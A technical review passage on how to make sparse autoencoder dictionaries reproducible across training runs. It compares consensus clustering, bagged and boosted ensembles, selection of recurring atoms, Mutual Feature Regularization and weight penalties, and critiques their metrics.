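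The number of components, $K$, that gives the most stable results isn't always the right one. It would have been wrong in Kotliar and colleagues' simulation, which had 14 true programs. They recommend weighing stability against reconstruction error and checking whether the components make biological sense. Their results weren't very sensitive to the choice of $K$. When they changed it by up to four in either direction, each step added or removed about one program and left the rest recognizable.

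*A flexible R package for nonnegative matrix factorization* describes the common rule of choosing the smallest number of groups $k$ at which the cophenetic correlation starts to fall. On the medulloblastoma data, the correlation dips at four groups and recovers at five, so this rule would select too few groups and miss the known subtype, which only appears at five.

### What changes with thousands of atoms

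The 96 GPT-2 dictionaries that Gerasimov and colleagues trained contain about 1.6 million atoms. Icasso compares every pair of components, and Aalto University says its practical limit is 1,000 to 2,000 components, less than an eighth of the atoms in one of these dictionaries. Storing the pairwise similarities for all 1.6 million atoms would take about 5 terabytes. K-means and nearest-neighbour searches don't need the full table of similarities. One pass of k-means with 16,384 clusters takes roughly $4 \times 10^{13}$ arithmetic operations, so a hundred passes would take less than 3% of the compute needed to train one of these SAEs on a billion tokens.

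Some of the formulas also work less well for sparse autoencoders. Icasso's score subtracts the average similarity to everything outside the cluster. With thousands of clusters, one near-duplicate hardly changes that average, so two halves of a split concept could both score close to 1. A score that compares each cluster with its nearest neighbour, such as the silhouette score in consensus NMF, would be lower for these halves. A gene-by-gene median makes sense when each coordinate is a gene, but the coordinates of a language model's residual stream are arbitrary, and rotating them would change the median. Averaging the atoms or picking a representative avoids this problem.

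Whether the method clusters atoms or activations also matters. FastICA first rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance. When it then keeps the sources uncorrelated, the correlation between two sources equals the cosine between their atoms, so clustering either one gives the same result. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that this correlation and cosine can differ widely in an SAE, so a tight cluster of atoms may contain latents that fire on different inputs.

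Refitting the codes also becomes harder. Kotliar and colleagues fitted 31 components to 2,000 genes, and least squares has one solution as long as the components are linearly independent. With 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, many codes can give the same reconstruction. The refit would need a limit on the number of active latents, and in practice probably a newly trained encoder.

Split and merged concepts are the most serious difficulty. Consensus NMF filters them out as occasional mistakes, but in SAEs they may be common, and both the split and merged versions may be reasonable. Suppose one run learns a general fruit direction, $(1, 0)$, while another learns apple, $(0.8, 0.6)$, and banana, $(0.8, -0.6)$. Fruit has a cosine of 0.8 with each of the others, but apple and banana have a cosine of only 0.28 with each other. The consensus then depends on the clustering method, and no result is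 clearly correct. A threshold of 0.7 links fruit to both, and a threshold of 0.9 leaves three separate atoms. Average linkage merges fruit with either apple or banana, depending on how the program breaks ties.

Thresholds as strict as Kotliar and colleagues' would discard most of a typical SAE dictionary. In Li's runs with different starts, the overlap at a cosine of 0.9 was only about 0.2. Even a threshold of 0.7 would remove some latents with clear meanings, such as the one for Supreme Court citations. An SAE latent that rarely recurs may be a real pattern, whereas an NMF component that rarely recurs is usually noise or a bad split.

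Repeated ICA can require thousands of runs. *ORAI1 mutation with mixed loss- and gain-of-function properties causes immunodeficiency and HLH* used 5,200 to analyse the white blood cells of one patient and some controls, with 200 runs for each number of components from 5 to 30. Training that many SAEs would be impractical, but it may not be necessary. Most atoms in the GPT-2 dictionaries recurred in either nearly all runs or nearly none. An atom that recurs in 95% of runs has about a 99.9% chance of appearing in at least three of five other runs, while an atom that recurs in 5% of runs has about a 0.1% chance. Six runs would therefore be enough to classify most atoms as recurring or not, provided that the runs start from different random weights.

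## Combining several sparse autoencoders

The simplest way to combine several SAEs is to keep every atom from every run and add up the outputs. Unlike Icasso or consensus NMF, this method doesn't use clustering or check whether the runs agree. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested two versions, naive bagging and boosting, named after standard methods for combining predictors in supervised learning.

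### Bagging and boosting as one large dictionary

In naive bagging, $J$ SAEs train separately on the same data from different initial weights, and the ensemble averages their reconstructions. If $g_j(x)$ is the reconstruction by SAE $j$, the output is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} g_j(x).$$

Ordinary bagging also trains each model on its own resample of the data. Gadgil and colleagues call their version "naive" because it omits this step. They left it out partly to isolate the effect of the initial weights and partly because resampling such large datasets takes too much memory and storage.

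Boosting trains the SAEs one after another. The first receives the activations, and each later one receives whatever the earlier ones failed to reconstruct:

$$r_1 = x, \qquad r_{j+1} = r_j - g_j(r_j), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} g_j(r_j).$$

Both outputs are weighted sums of atoms plus a bias, so either ensemble has a single large dictionary and a single long code:

$$W_{\text{dec}} = \bigl[\,W_{\text{dec}}^{(1)} \cdots W_{\text{dec}}^{(J)}\,\bigr], \qquad z = \bigl(\alpha z^{(1)}, \ldots, \alpha z^{(J)}\bigr),$$

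with $\alpha = 1/J$ for bagging and $\alpha = 1$ for boosting. Bagging therefore averages the reconstructions but not the atoms. If all eight runs learn a direction for percent signs, the combined dictionary contains eight near-copies of it, each active at an eighth of its usual strength. A bagged ensemble of ReLU SAEs is just a wider ReLU SAE. A boosted ensemble has no one-step encoder, because the second SAE can't start until the first has finished.

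The results below compare eight TopK SAEs ($k = 128$) with one on Pythia-160M. The expanded SAE is a single SAE with as many latents as the eight combined.

| | One SAE | Expanded SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | 16,128 | 129,024 | 129,024 | 129,024 |
| Active latents per token, up to | 128 | about 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Training time on one GPU | 5.7 hours | 29.5 hours | 45.7 hours | 48.3 hours |
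| Average time to process one batch | 0.18 s | 0.18 s | 0.55 s | 0.89 s |

With eight GPUs, bagging takes no longer than training one SAE. Boosting has to train its SAEs one after another, and it took more than five days on Gemma 2 2B.

The second row is the biggest problem for anyone who wants a sparse description, because it uses 1,024 latents to describe one token. Pythia's activations have only 768 coordinates, so 768 independent directions can reconstruct any activation exactly if their weights can take any value. Using more latents than that is no longer sparse coding in the usual sense. Gadgil and colleagues reply that each member of the ensemble is still sparse, and that a language model can explain the ensemble's latents about as well as those of a single SAE. But that test scores latents one at a time, and someone trying to understand a particular token would still have eight times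 as many to read.

### Reconstruction

Gadgil and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on GELU-1L (a one-layer language model), TopK SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and JumpReLU SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained each SAE on 800 million tokens, with settings chosen to bring a single SAE close to 90% explained variance. They tried to match the expanded SAE's L0 to that of the boosted ensemble.

| | GELU-1L: R² | Pythia: R² | Gemma: R² | GELU-1L: stability | Pythia: stability | Gemma: stability |
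|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE | 0.875 | 0.906 | 0.920 | 0.705 | 0.677 | 0.581 |
| Expanded SAE | 0.946 | 0.987 | 0.948 | 0.372 | 0.204 | 0.268 |
| Bagging, 8 SAEs | 0.895 | 0.929 | 0.974 | 0.745 | 0.731 | 0.633 |
| Boosting, 8 SAEs | 0.961 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.707 | 0.680 | 0.583 |

Boosting reconstructs best on all three models. To see why, suppose an input $(4, 1)$ contains a strong common concept and a weak rare one, and each SAE can use only one latent. The bagged SAEs will probably all represent the common concept and output $(4, 0)$, so their average is also $(4, 0)$. In boosting, the second SAE receives the remainder, $(0, 1)$, and can learn the rare concept.

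Averaging removes only the errors that differ between runs. If $B$ is the squared error of the average reconstruction over infinitely many runs, and $V$ is the variance of single runs around that average, the expected error of a bagged ensemble is

$$B + \frac{V}{J}.$$

The published errors are enough to estimate both terms. On Pythia, the mean squared error was 32.97 for one SAE and 24.70 for eight bagged SAEs, which gives $V \approx 9.4$ and $B \approx 23.5$. Bagging more SAEs would therefore not bring the error below about 23.5, whereas boosting eight SAEs brought it down to 0.85. The same calculation gives a limit for bagging of about 34 on GELU-1L and 165 on Gemma, compared with errors of 12.5 and 46.5 for boosting.

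Boosting has diminishing returns. The first Pythia SAE removed about 91% of the variance, and each of the next seven removed on average about 41% of what was left. Gadgil and colleagues also prove a bound on boosting's error, but the proof assumes that the training error becomes small and that the error on new data does too. They acknowledge that the result is unsurprising given those assumptions.

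### What the stability score measures

Bagging has the highest stability in the table. Gadgil and colleagues attribute this to bagging reducing variance, but their proof is about the variance of the reconstruction, and bagging does not change the atoms that each run learned. The improvement must come from how they compute the score.

They repeated each experiment five times and compared every atom with all the atoms from the other four repetitions at once:

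$$\text{stability}_s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\max_{s' \neq s,\; j}\; a_i^{(s)} \cdot a_j^{(s')}.$$

The maximum is taken over four other SAEs for a single SAE, but over four other ensembles, or 32 SAEs, for a bagged ensemble of eight. The atoms being scored come from the same kind of run in both cases, so a single SAE would be expected to get the ensemble's score if it were compared with 32 others instead of four. The entire gain from bagging, between 0.04 and 0.054, comes from having more candidates for each match.

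Most of these extra matches are probably real, though. In 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction has a cosine of about 0.154 among the atoms of four SAEs and 0.170 among those of 32. This 0.016 increase is less than a third of the gain on Pythia. The rest of the gain presumably comes from atoms that only some runs find. An atom with a 10% chance of appearing in any one run has a 34% chance of appearing in at least one of four runs and a 97% chance of appearing in at least one of 32. With enough runs, the score would count almost any atom that ever recurs as stable.

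The gain is small because such atoms are a minority. In the Pythia runs of Paulo and Belrose, a latent has on average a 42% chance of appearing in another run, and about 35% of latents have no counterpart in any of eight others. If every latent had the same 42% chance, only about 1% would have no counterpart. A large share of latents therefore have a very low chance of recurring, and searching eight runs instead of one finds few of them a counterpart.

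Having many candidates isn't enough to produce a high score. The expanded SAE's atoms have as many candidates as those of a bagged ensemble, but its score on Pythia is 0.204, not far above the 0.170 expected for random directions. Gadgil and colleagues take this to suggest that larger SAEs can learn unreliable features. But the expanded SAE also had to match the boosted ensemble's L0, so on Pythia it used about 1,024 active latents, well above the 384 at which the spark condition becomes impossible to meet in 768 dimensions. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as the number of latents or active latents grows, and here both grew eightfold. Some of the latents may also have been dead, with atoms still close to their random starting directions. A dictionary of the same size with $k = 128$ would have been a more informative baseline.

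Boosted ensembles also had eight times as many candidates, but their scores were within 0.003 of a single SAE's on all three models. Perhaps the later SAEs learn atoms that recur less often, and the extra candidates offset this. Or the extra candidates may help little, because an SAE trained on the third residual has little in common with one trained on the sixth. Scoring each stage separately against the same stage in the other ensembles would show which explanation is right.

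### Effects of duplicate atoms on downstream tasks

The near-copies in a bagged dictionary are harmless if a task needs only one latent. In one test, Gadgil and colleagues picked the latent that best separated texts with and without a concept, then trained a classifier on that latent. On Gemma, the classifier's accuracy at distinguishing one-star from five-star reviews was 0.883 with the bagged ensemble, 0.797 with one SAE and 0.786 with the expanded SAE. Bagging was also best on two of the other three concepts.

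On Pythia-70M, a single SAE's accuracy at recognizing programming languages rose from 0.711 to 0.805 when it could use five latents instead of one. The bagged ensemble's accuracy rose only from 0.715 to 0.728, probably because its five best latents were mostly versions of the same one. The boosted ensemble, which is less likely to contain such duplicates, improved from 0.682 to 0.795.

Removing a concept is even harder, because switching off one copy leaves the others active. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether switching off a few latents damages a classifier for one concept without affecting the classifiers for others. On Pythia-160M, bagging scored 0.016 and a single SAE scored 0.264. On Gemma, bagging scored 0.016 and a single SAE scored 0.096.

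But duplicates don't explain every result. Another test switches off 20 latents related to gender, to stop a classifier from using gender to guess a person's profession. A score of 1 means the classifier does as well as one trained on balanced data. On Pythia-70M, bagging was worse than a single SAE on three of the four pairs of professions and no better on the fourth, as the duplicates would suggest. On Pythia-160M, it was better on all four, for example 0.700 against 0.626 for professors and nurses. Boosting usually did best on this test, although its scores on Pythia-70M were all below 0.07.

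### Union and consensus over eight runs

Bagging keeps everything that any run finds, so apart from the duplicates, its dictionary is the union of the runs. The alternative is to require an atom to appear in several runs. If an atom has probability $p$ of appearing in each run, and the runs are independent, its chances under the two rules are

$$P(\text{at least 1 of 8}) = 1 - (1-p)^8, \qquad P(\text{at least 4 of 8}) = \sum_{i=4}^{8}\binom{8}{i}p^i(1-p)^{8-i}.$$

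| Chance of appearing in one run | At least one of eight | At least four of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.9996 |
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.005 |

Both rules keep practically every atom that recurs 90% of the time. The union also keeps more than half of the atoms that recur 10% of the time, while requiring an atom to appear in four runs removes nearly all of them. The four-run rule is unreliable only for atoms that recur at rates in between, and these atoms are fairly uncommon in the GPT-2 runs of Gerasimov and colleagues.

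These percentages understate the effect on the whole dictionary, because there must be many more rare atoms than any one run contains. If each run has 100 atoms, on average 50 with $p = 0.9$ and 50 with $p = 0.1$, there must be about 56 frequent atoms ($50/0.9$) and 500 rare ones ($50/0.1$) in total. The union of eight runs then has about 340 different atoms, 84% of them rare. The consensus has about 58, nearly all frequent.

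Both sizes have drawbacks. The union is more than three times as large as one run's dictionary, while the consensus has 42 fewer atoms and would probably reconstruct worse. The consensus might also omit clearly interpretable latents that recur in only one run out of ten. The calculation doesn't apply to runs that share a starting decoder.

### An SAE built from the atoms that recur most

Gerasimov and colleagues built a warm start from pooled GPT-2 atoms and avoided the problem of size by ranking the atoms by how often they recur instead of setting a minimum number of runs. To remove near-duplicates, they went through the atoms of all the source SAEs in order and added an atom to the pool only if its cosine similarity with every atom already there was below 0.7. They then trained the SAE for about 2 million tokens, starting from the 16,384 top-ranked atoms.

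The combined SAE is as large as an ordinary SAE and takes no more compute to run. Making it requires training every source SAE on a billion tokens, but the final training adds only 0.2% of one such run. Four to ten source SAEs were enough to fill most of the dictionary with frequently recurring atoms.

The filter keeps the first version of each concept and does not average it with later ones. When a concept is split in some runs, the order of the runs can therefore change which concepts the final dictionary contains. In the earlier example, the fruit direction has a cosine above 0.7 with both apple and banana, which are not close to each other. If fruit comes first, the filter rejects both apple and banana, but if apple and banana come first, it keeps both and rejects fruit.

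A dictionary of randomly chosen pool atoms explained somewhat less variance than the selected one. One made of the atoms that recurred least did worse even than an SAE trained from random weights for the same 2 million tokens. The selected SAE, which nearly matched an ordinary one in explained variance, also held up on the downstream tests:

| | Ordinary TopK SAE | SAE of recurring atoms |
|---|---|---|
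| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Quality of automatic explanations | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.107 | 0.090 |

It makes sense that leaving out unstable atoms has so little effect. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random unstable latents in an ordinary SAE, explained variance barely fell. It fell much more when they switched off random stable latents, even though they switched off four times as many unstable ones to allow for those firing less often.

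But the brief training also made some of the selected atoms less reproducible. In the plotted example, every selected atom had at least about a 30% chance of appearing in another run before the training, and some fell below that afterward. So the consensus dictionary was not a local minimum of the ordinary loss, since training would not have moved it away from one. Two million tokens is a very short run, and longer training might well have moved more atoms away from the consensus. Freezing the atoms and training only the encoder would prevent this, though it might make reconstruction worse.

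The experiment shows that selection can reduce the number of unstable atoms with almost no loss of explained variance but, as the paper acknowledges, only when there are several runs to select from. It doesn't show that a single run could do the same. The source runs were also trained on the same activations in the same order, so an atom that recurs across them is robust to different initial weights but may not be robust to different data. The most direct test would be to build two SAEs this way from separate sets of source runs and measure how well they agree, but nobody seems to have published one.

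### A core of latents carried from run to run

Few other SAEs use atoms selected across runs. The closest example is *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2025), which selected latents by their usefulness to the language model instead of by a vote among independent runs. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, so its first latents must reconstruct the input reasonably well without the rest.

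They started with a published Matryoshka SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents, and trained seven more in sequence. After each run, they scored the latents of the smallest nested dictionary by multiplying each latent's activation by the sensitivity of the model's next-token loss to its atom. They kept the smallest set of latents that accounted for 90% of the total score. The next run reused the encoder rows of these latents, kept them frozen, and learned everything else, including the latents' atoms, from a new random start. The final core is the 197 latents selected after both of the last two runs.

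Being selected twice doesn't show that two runs discovered a latent independently. A latent that the sixth run learned for the first time could enter the core if it scored well in that run and again in the seventh, where its encoder row was frozen. The seventh run would show only that the direction was still useful with a newly trained atom.

As a control, Martin-Linares and Ling trained an SAE with a core of 197 random encoder rows. Training drove the activity of the random core toward zero, while the selected core stayed in use. This shows that not just any frozen directions will work. A stronger control, using the 197 highest-scoring latents from a single run, would show whether the seven cycles achieve anything that one doesn't.

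New SAEs with the selected core did better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on some benchmarks, particularly feature absorption, but their automatic explanations got much worse at the lowest L0. In the main comparison, the core latents were exempt from the sparsity limit, so these SAEs could have more active latents. A version that counted the core toward the limit showed similar trends.

The method also needs a suitable sparsity. Of the settings Martin-Linares and Ling tried, many latents carried over from one cycle to the next only at $k = 160$ and $k = 320$. Every SAE built on the core has the same 197 encoder directions by construction, about 0.3% of its latents. The thresholds and atoms of these shared latents can still differ, and Martin-Linares and Ling did not measure whether the remaining latents agreed any better between seeds.

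## Training runs together with a penalty for disagreement

Bagging, boosting and consensus all start from SAEs that have finished training. Another option is to train several SAEs side by side and add a term to the loss that grows when their atoms differ. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (Marks, Paren and colleagues, 2024) proposed this as Mutual Feature Regularization (MFR), about two months before Paulo and Belrose showed how widely separate runs disagree. Marks and colleagues mainly wanted SAEs to recover more of the true features in the data, rather than to make training reproducible. They guessed that a feature is more likely to be real if several SAEs learn it.

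MFR builds on co-training, a 1998 method in which two classifiers improve each other by trying to agree. Co-training assumes that each classifier sees a different view of the data and that these views are independent given the correct label, so agreement between the classifiers is evidence that they are right. SAEs trained with MFR all see the same kind of activations, so their agreement is weaker evidence, because a quirk of the data or the training procedure could mislead all of them in the same way.

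### The penalty and its gradient

Suppose $N$ SAEs train in parallel with dictionaries $W^{(1)}, \ldots, W^{(N)}$. MFR adds this term to their reconstruction losses:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1 - \text{MMCS}(W^{(i)}, W^{(j)})\bigr), \qquad \text{MMCS}(W^{(i)}, W^{(j)}) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a \in W^{(i)}}\;\max_{b \in W^{(j)}}\cos(a, b).$$

MMCS is the mean max cosine similarity, and one minus MMCS is the nearest-neighbour distance that Brzozowski and Chung tracked during training. The loss includes the maximum, so every training step recomputes the nearest neighbours, and an atom's nearest neighbour can change. Marks and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm only to analyse finished SAEs.

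If $a$ and its nearest neighbour $b$ both have length one, the gradient of their cosine with respect to $a$ is

$$b - (a \cdot b)\,a.$$

This is the part of $b$ perpendicular to $a$, so following it turns $a$ toward $b$. The gradient for $b$ likewise turns $b$ toward $a$. The paper mentions no step that holds one of the SAEs fixed, so presumably both atoms move. The SAEs use the transpose of the encoder as the decoder, so turning an atom also changes which inputs activate its latent. The biases get no gradient from the penalty.

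The sum includes each pair of SAEs only once, always searching from the lower-numbered SAE to the higher-numbered one. An atom of the second SAE that is nobody's nearest neighbour therefore gets no gradient from the penalty either. Two dictionaries with two atoms each show what can happen:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0.3, 0) |
| $a_2$ | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.712, 0.716, 0) |
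| $b_1$ | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.896, 0.472, 0) |
| $b_2$ | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

Before the update, $b_1$ is the nearest neighbour of both $a_1$ (cosine 0.8) and $a_2$ (0.96). The mean cosine is 0.88, so with $\alpha = 1$ the penalty is 0.12. The right-hand column shows one step of gradient descent on the penalty alone, with a learning rate of 1. For example, the step adds half of $b_1 - 0.8\,a_1 = (0, 0.6, 0)$ to $a_1$. The penalty falls to 0.03.

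The one-to-one matched cosine similarity barely changes, from 0.48 to 0.49, because $b_2$ still has no counterpart. The cosine between $a_1$ and $a_2$ rises from 0.6 to 0.88, so the first dictionary is moving toward having two copies of one atom. In real training, the reconstruction loss counteracts this because a duplicate is mostly a wasted latent. A one-to-one pairing inside the loss would have avoided the problem here by pulling $a_1$ and $b_2$ together, but it takes far more compute.

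Nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching give nearly the same results for SAEs trained separately, but their results may differ for SAEs trained to score well on nearest-neighbour matching.

### Recovering known features

Marks and colleagues first tried the method on synthetic data with 512 true features in 256 dimensions. They trained two SAEs in parallel on 100 million examples, giving each SAE 512 latents and $k = 36$. Their description of the data is inconsistent. They divide the features into 12 groups and build each input from three features of one randomly chosen group, but they also state that 36 features are active. If three is right, $k$ was 12 times too large.

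They first checked whether atoms learned by both of two ordinary SAEs were closer to true features. An atom's similarity to the other SAE correlated with its similarity to the true features at 0.625, so agreement is informative but accounts for only about 39% of the variance.

The exception was a group of atoms that were very similar in both SAEs but resembled no true feature. Their latents rarely fired. Some runs had about 15 of these atoms and others about 5, with nothing in between. Marks and colleagues attributed the difference to the initial weights, and they could often tell within the first 100 training steps which kind of run they had, by measuring how many latents stayed inactive.

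A penalty for disagreement can't be expected to remove such atoms, since the SAEs already agree on them. MFR therefore also draws new random weights for an SAE if too many of its latents are inactive. This raised the correlation from 0.625 to 0.668.

With both the penalty and the restart rule, the SAEs recovered more of the true features than ordinary SAEs did, and the false atoms they shared disappeared. The penalty's contribution is less clear. Adding it to SAEs that already used the restart rule changed the final reconstruction loss by only 2.4%. The restart rule uses information from one SAE at a time, so anyone could use it in a single run without training a second SAE.

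### GPT-2 and brain recordings

The experiment on a language model used the output of the first feedforward layer of GPT-2 Small. Marks and colleagues trained five ordinary SAEs and five with MFR, each with 3,072 latents, on 2 million tokens. The five SAEs in each set had different values of $k$, and the penalty applied jointly to the five trained with MFR. The researchers set $\alpha$ so that the penalty and the reconstruction loss were equal at the start, and phased the penalty in over the first 100 steps to keep the SAEs from becoming too similar too early.

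| $k$ | Error, ordinary | Error, MFR | Change | GPT-2's loss, ordinary | GPT-2's loss, MFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00160 | 0.00132 | −17.5% | 10.80 | 10.12 |
| 12 | 0.00135 | 0.00121 | −10.4% | 10.30 | 9.78 |
| 18 | 0.00122 | 0.00116 | −4.9% | 9.74 | 9.37 |
| 24 | 0.00112 | 0.00114 | +1.8% | 10.51 | 10.14 |
| 30 | 0.00105 | 0.00114 | +8.6% | 10.53 | 9.62 |

The abstract gives the best improvement as 21.21%, which is the difference between the ordinary SAE's error and the MFR error, divided by the MFR error. Dividing by the ordinary SAE's error, as is usual, gives 17.5%, and the average over the five SAEs is 4.5%.

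The last two columns show GPT-2's next-token loss when the SAE's output replaces the real activations. MFR gives a lower loss at every $k$, but all ten SAEs left GPT-2 not much better than guessing uniformly among its 50,257 tokens, and one left it no better. Uniform guessing would give a loss of 10.8, and GPT-2's normal loss on this text is 3.12. The SAEs were trained on only two million tokens, a five-hundredth of what Gerasimov and colleagues used for each GPT-2 SAE.

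Differences in how well the atoms are trained might explain the pattern in the errors. In a short run, an SAE with $k = 30$ updates its latents five times as often as one with $k = 6$, so its atoms are probably better trained. Because the penalty pulls the SAEs' atoms together, it would then help the sparser SAEs and hurt the others. If so, the gain might shrink with longer training, or disappear if all the SAEs had the same $k$. With only one SAE per setting, it's also hard to say how much of the difference is noise.

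Marks and colleagues repeated the experiment on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, with 4,096 latents and $k$ from 12 to 60. The error again fell for smaller values of $k$ and rose for larger ones, with a mean improvement of 1.8%. They suggest that MFR helps less here because brain recordings may not contain more features than dimensions.

None of these results measure how well the SAEs agreed. The paper compares their decoders to check whether the penalty made sparse SAEs too much like dense ones, and finds that the MFR decoders were on average further apart than the ordinary ones. But it used the L2 distance between weight matrices, apparently without matching the atoms first, so two copies of one dictionary in different orders would look far apart. It is therefore unknown whether, on real data, the penalty made even the SAEs that trained together agree.

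### What the penalty costs

The drawback is having to train $N$ SAEs to get one. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be justified for large dictionaries, but they think it is worthwhile for small models. Training all ten GPT-2 SAEs took about two hours on one GPU.

The penalty also takes compute, because it needs the cosine between every atom of one SAE and every atom of another. In the GPT-2 experiment, that is ten pairs of dictionaries with about 9.4 million cosines each, or roughly $7 \times 10^{10}$ multiplications per step. Encoding and decoding the batch of 500 tokens with all five SAEs takes about $1.2 \times 10^{10}$ multiplications if the decoder doesn't exploit sparsity. Larger batches would reduce the penalty's share of the compute, but more latents would increase it, because the penalty's compute grows with the square of the number of latents while that of ordinary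 training grows linearly. Updating the list of nearest neighbours only every hundred steps would avoid most of the penalty's compute.

### Later work

There seems to be no published replication of MFR. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* describes MFR as making parallel SAEs converge and contrasts it with the sequential method of Martin-Linares and Ling, but the paper tests a penalty on the size of the weights instead. Choi and colleagues did not include MFR in their comparison of seven methods.

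*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one of the closest successors to MFR, trains jointly on activations from several models and penalizes differences between their codes. Each model has some latents in common with the others and some of its own, and the penalty pushes the common latents to fire on the same inputs with similar strength. If this design were applied to runs with different seeds, it would directly encourage their codes to agree, which MFR doesn't do, and would let each run keep some atoms that the other lacks.

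Alignment can make reconstruction worse when the directions being aligned really do differ. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) analyses SAEs for images and text, where the same concept may have a different direction in each. If two equally common features have directions with a cosine of 0.8, a single atom can capture at most 90% of their combined squared length, while two atoms can capture all of it. This problem doesn't arise for two runs with different seeds trained on the same activations, because a true feature has the same direction in both.

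In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues use "consistency regularization" to mean a penalty that makes a single SAE assign latents consistently across different inputs, rather than one that compares runs. The penalty is meant to reduce split and absorbed features.

### Whether the penalty treats a cause

Song and colleagues object that MFR "addresses the effect rather than underlying causes". They don't elaborate, but the two explanations for why runs differ clarify the objection.

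The objection is right if several dictionaries fit the data equally well, as when any pair of perpendicular axes can describe a plane. One pair of SAEs trained with MFR might settle on axes at 10 degrees, and another pair, trained separately, on axes at 50 degrees. The penalty is zero within each pair, but the cosine between the two solutions is 0.77. Rotating all the dictionaries in a group by the same angle leaves the penalty unchanged, so it can't favour one angle over another. Training ten SAEs together instead of two wouldn't help, because the average of ten random directions is just as random as one.

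The data may instead favour certain atoms, with each run missing some of them. If one SAE has found such an atom, the reconstruction loss tends to keep it in place, and the penalty can pull a nearby atom of the other SAE toward it. In the best case, both SAEs would have the atom in three quarters of pairs if a single run finds it half the time. The penalty would then reduce one cause of disagreement by helping both SAEs escape poor local minima. However, a dictionary of fixed size can't keep everything that either SAE finds, and the penalty could also pull a good atom out of place.

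Song and colleagues also point out that runs can agree without any such mechanism. They trained TopK SAEs separately on Pythia-160M and got a matched cosine similarity of about 0.80, although they had chosen the training settings that gave the highest agreement. They still list explicit consistency regularizers among the open questions, so they object more to MFR as a full solution than to the idea of a penalty.

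### The test across separately trained groups

Song and colleagues define consistency as agreement between independent runs, but SAEs trained with MFR are not independent. A large enough $\alpha$ can make any two of them agree, whatever the data. Their dictionaries would seem to stabilize, though the penalty alone could be bringing them together.

The loss of independence also makes agreement less useful as a sign of quality. In Choi and colleagues' synthetic experiments, agreement between seeds correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary, but those runs could not influence each other. A penalty can raise agreement directly, so the correlation might not hold for SAEs trained together.

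A fair test of whether the penalty makes training more reproducible would compare SAEs from separate groups. For example, one could train ten pairs, each with its own initial weights and batch order, and apply the penalty only within pairs. One could then take one SAE from each pair, so that none had influenced another, remove dead latents and duplicates, and compare their matched cosine similarity with that of ten ordinary SAEs. If ordinary runs agree at 0.60 and partners at 0.95, a score of 0.60 across pairs would mean that the penalty had only made partners match each other, while a score of 0.75 would mean that it had made training more reproducible.

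The comparison would need two more baselines. One is SAEs trained individually with the restart rule but no penalty, because the rule alone might improve agreement. The other is ordinary SAEs trained for twice as long, because each pair uses at least twice the compute of one SAE, and Song and colleagues found that agreement keeps rising during training.

Nobody appears to have run this test on MFR or any other penalty between runs. The synthetic results provide some indirect evidence, because SAEs can be compared against true features that they can't influence. If an atom in each of two separate groups has a cosine of 0.95 with the same true feature, and their errors are unrelated, the two atoms have a cosine of about 0.90 with each other. Better recovery of the true features should therefore improve agreement across groups, at least on similar data. GPT-2 has no such reference, and the published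 experiment can't be reanalysed as a test across groups because it included only one group trained with the penalty.

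## Constraints that narrow the solutions open to a single run

MFR needs at least two SAEs to produce one. Four other methods use less compute because they change only the loss or the weights of a single run. They aim to reduce the number of different dictionaries that training could produce. One penalizes large weights, another fixes the relation between each encoder row and its atom, a third ranks the latents, and the last gives more weight to errors in directions where the activations vary little. A higher agreement score doesn't show on its own that a constraint has worked, because the constraint may only have changed how many latents are dead. It therefore matters whether agreement rose over all latents or only over live ones.

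### Penalizing large weights

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds one term to the usual loss:

$$L = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(z) + \lambda_w\bigl(\|W_{\text{enc}}\|_p^p + \|W_{\text{dec}}\|_p^p\bigr).$$

With $p = 1$ the new term is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, and with $p = 2$ it is the sum of their squares. If every atom has length one, the squares of the decoder weights always add up to $m$, so the L2 penalty acts only on the encoder.

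The penalty shrinks the encoder row of any latent that contributes little to reconstruction, and some of these latents collapse to zero. Among encoder rows that do the same job, it also favours shorter ones. Suppose a row $w$ must have inner product 1 with its atom $a$, so that the latent measures the atom's strength correctly. The shortest such row is $a$ itself, so the penalty pulls encoder rows toward their atoms.

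Rotating the encoder and decoder together leaves the sum of squares unchanged, so the L2 penalty doesn't favor either of two dictionaries that are rotations of each other. The L1 penalty depends on the coordinate axes, which are the same in every run, so it could favor the same dictionary each time. But the axes of a language model's residual stream are arbitrary, so the choice of dictionary would be arbitrary too.

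The first tests used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The SAEs took the 784 pixels as input and had 1,568 latents, and each setting was run with three seeds. In the table, a tied start means the encoder began as the decoder's transpose. The SAEs with a tied start also kept their atoms at length one. A latent counts as live if its encoder row and atom have a cosine similarity above 0.1.

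| | Mean nearest-neighbour cosine, all latents | Atoms with a neighbour above 0.7, all latents | Strictly shared, all latents | Strictly shared, live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untied start, no penalty | 0.240 | 3.6% | 0% | 0% |
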